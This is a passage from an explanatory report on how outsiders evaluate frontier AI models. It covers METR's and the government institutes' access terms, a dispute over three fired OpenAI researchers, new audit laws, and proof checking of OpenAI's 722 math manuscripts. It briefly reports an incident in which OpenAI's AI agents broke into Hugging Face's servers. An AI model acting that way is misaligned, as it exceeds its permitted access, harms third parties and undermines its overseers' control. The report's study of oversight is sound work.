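| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model with raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's approval required |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of API access; for Mythos 5.1, also 212 benchmark scores and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off the final text |
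| Frontier Risk Report, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The best internal models with raw reasoning, plus non-public information | No approval of the report, but companies could withhold non-public information |

OpenAI's right of approval seems to have been less restrictive in practice than it sounds. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

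The agreements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* removed that right, which was a clear improvement. But they also let any company leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

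METR depends on the companies but doesn't always agree with them. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument with access to additional private material, and didn't need to run a model to do so.

Evaluators with early access may do less testing than readers would expect from the word "evaluation". For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on past trends, which it supplemented with its own tests. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and said it was not verifying whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Ten business days is a short time to learn how to get the best performance from a new model, so these tests have the same elicitation problem as any others.

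A model tested before release may also differ from the one released. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model, but the findings dated from 23 September. In its fuller assessment of Anthropic, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". As with o3, a reader would want to know how much the model changed between testing and release.

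#### Government institutes

AISI also works with developers by invitation. The subtitle of its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told a reporter that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the companies still decide whether to give AISI access to their models.

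The institute's best-known check of a closed model came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access. It released its findings six days after the announcement. These findings were much better evidence than Anthropic's own claims for people who couldn't test Mythos themselves.

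AISI publishes only some of its results. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and would hold back proprietary or security-related findings. This makes sense for tests of hacking or biological weapons, but outsiders can't rerun tests whose details are secret. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says that AISI's tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe, so a developer that advertised "tested by AISI" as a mark of approval would be misusing the result.

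The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers from both institutes access to models, training data and the classifiers that block harmful requests. This goes well beyond black-box access and is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. However, the purpose was to find weaknesses in the safeguards, and the companies announced the work in their own blog posts, which AISI welcomed in a post of its own.

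Of the three evaluators, METR publishes the most detail about the terms of its access. The two institutes can obtain things that a company might not show a nonprofit. AISI's report on Mythos was the most useful to outsiders because it came out while they were still deciding how to respond.

#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on employees willing to answer its questions. In October 2026, the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how freely employees can answer. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the firings on 2 October and cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI made a public statement a week later.

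The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

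OpenAI has not publicly described what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to a trusted evaluator. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less, and evaluators might not notice what they weren't told. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

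The relationship between OpenAI and METR survived in some form. METR published its work on OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, about two weeks after OpenAI's statement, although the testing may predate the dismissals.

### Checks that need no invitation

The law can require developers to allow outside evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties give it leverage over developers that neither METR nor AISI has. The Commission will need people who know how to run the tests, and METR already gives technical help to its European AI Office.

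A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

An auditor with access to internal records could find out things that no API can reveal, such as how many versions of a model a company tested before publishing the best score, or whether benchmark questions got into the training data. Whether auditors will check such things depends on how regulators and companies interpret the requirement, and the EU and Illinois laws both mainly address safety, not inflated benchmark scores. The auditors' independence will matter too, especially if developers choose and pay them. Casper and colleagues point to US financial auditing, where the law sets rules on conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards.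 AI auditing had no widely adopted norms when they wrote.

Annual audits also can't keep up with model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. An audit of a particular model would often describe one that customers no longer used, so auditors will probably learn more from the company's methods and records than from any single score.

### Checking the result instead of the model

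Sometimes outsiders can check a model's output directly, without access to the model. Mathematics is the clearest case. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so an accepted proof establishes the theorem whether a person, a public model or a secret model wrote it.

A human still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the computer checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the code. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgot this could write a formal statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. The method works well because reading a statement usually takes far less time than checking a long proof.

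The advantage is smaller in other fields. Anthropic says in its announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Anyone with the proof file could check the proof by computer, but this would not confirm that the work took 30 hours. A laboratory would have to build and test the devices, and physicists would have to read the black-hole papers.

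#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts with results on 372 problems and attributed them to an unreleased model. Outsiders could not query the model, so the manuscripts were their evidence of what it could do.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% isn't an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

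How much a reader can trust a manuscript depends on how it was checked. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. For those, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statements correctly express the intended results. Mathematicians need to read the other 400 or so themselves. OpenAI itself warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

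Even the checked proofs leave most questions about the model open, including its success rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That makes 372 a rate of about 9%, and the rate for complete solutions is lower because some of the 372 are partial progress. Readers couldn't tell from the proofs whether the model solves nearly every problem it sees or one in a thousand, and the figure of 4,000 comes only from OpenAI.

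The amount of computing required is similarly uncertain. OpenAI estimated that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If the failed problems used as much computing as the successful ones, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem with a result. The 32-hour figure is more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a problem, since most attempts fail.

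Readers also can't tell from a proof who contributed to it. A company's mathematicians might have chosen promising problems, broken them into steps or discarded bad drafts. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI said the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. Extensive human help is unlikely overall, because no research group could have guided hundreds of proofs in detail in a short time, but it remains possible for the few results that attracted the most attention.

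Outsiders could fill some of these gaps without access to the model. A panel of mathematicians could choose 100 open problems at random from a long published list and send them to OpenAI, which would agree in advance to publish every attempt, successful or not. Lean would do most of the marking. If the true success rate were 9%, the standard error would be about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish that rate from 1%. The panel would still have to trust OpenAI about the cost and the human help, unless OpenAI let a panel member watch the run.
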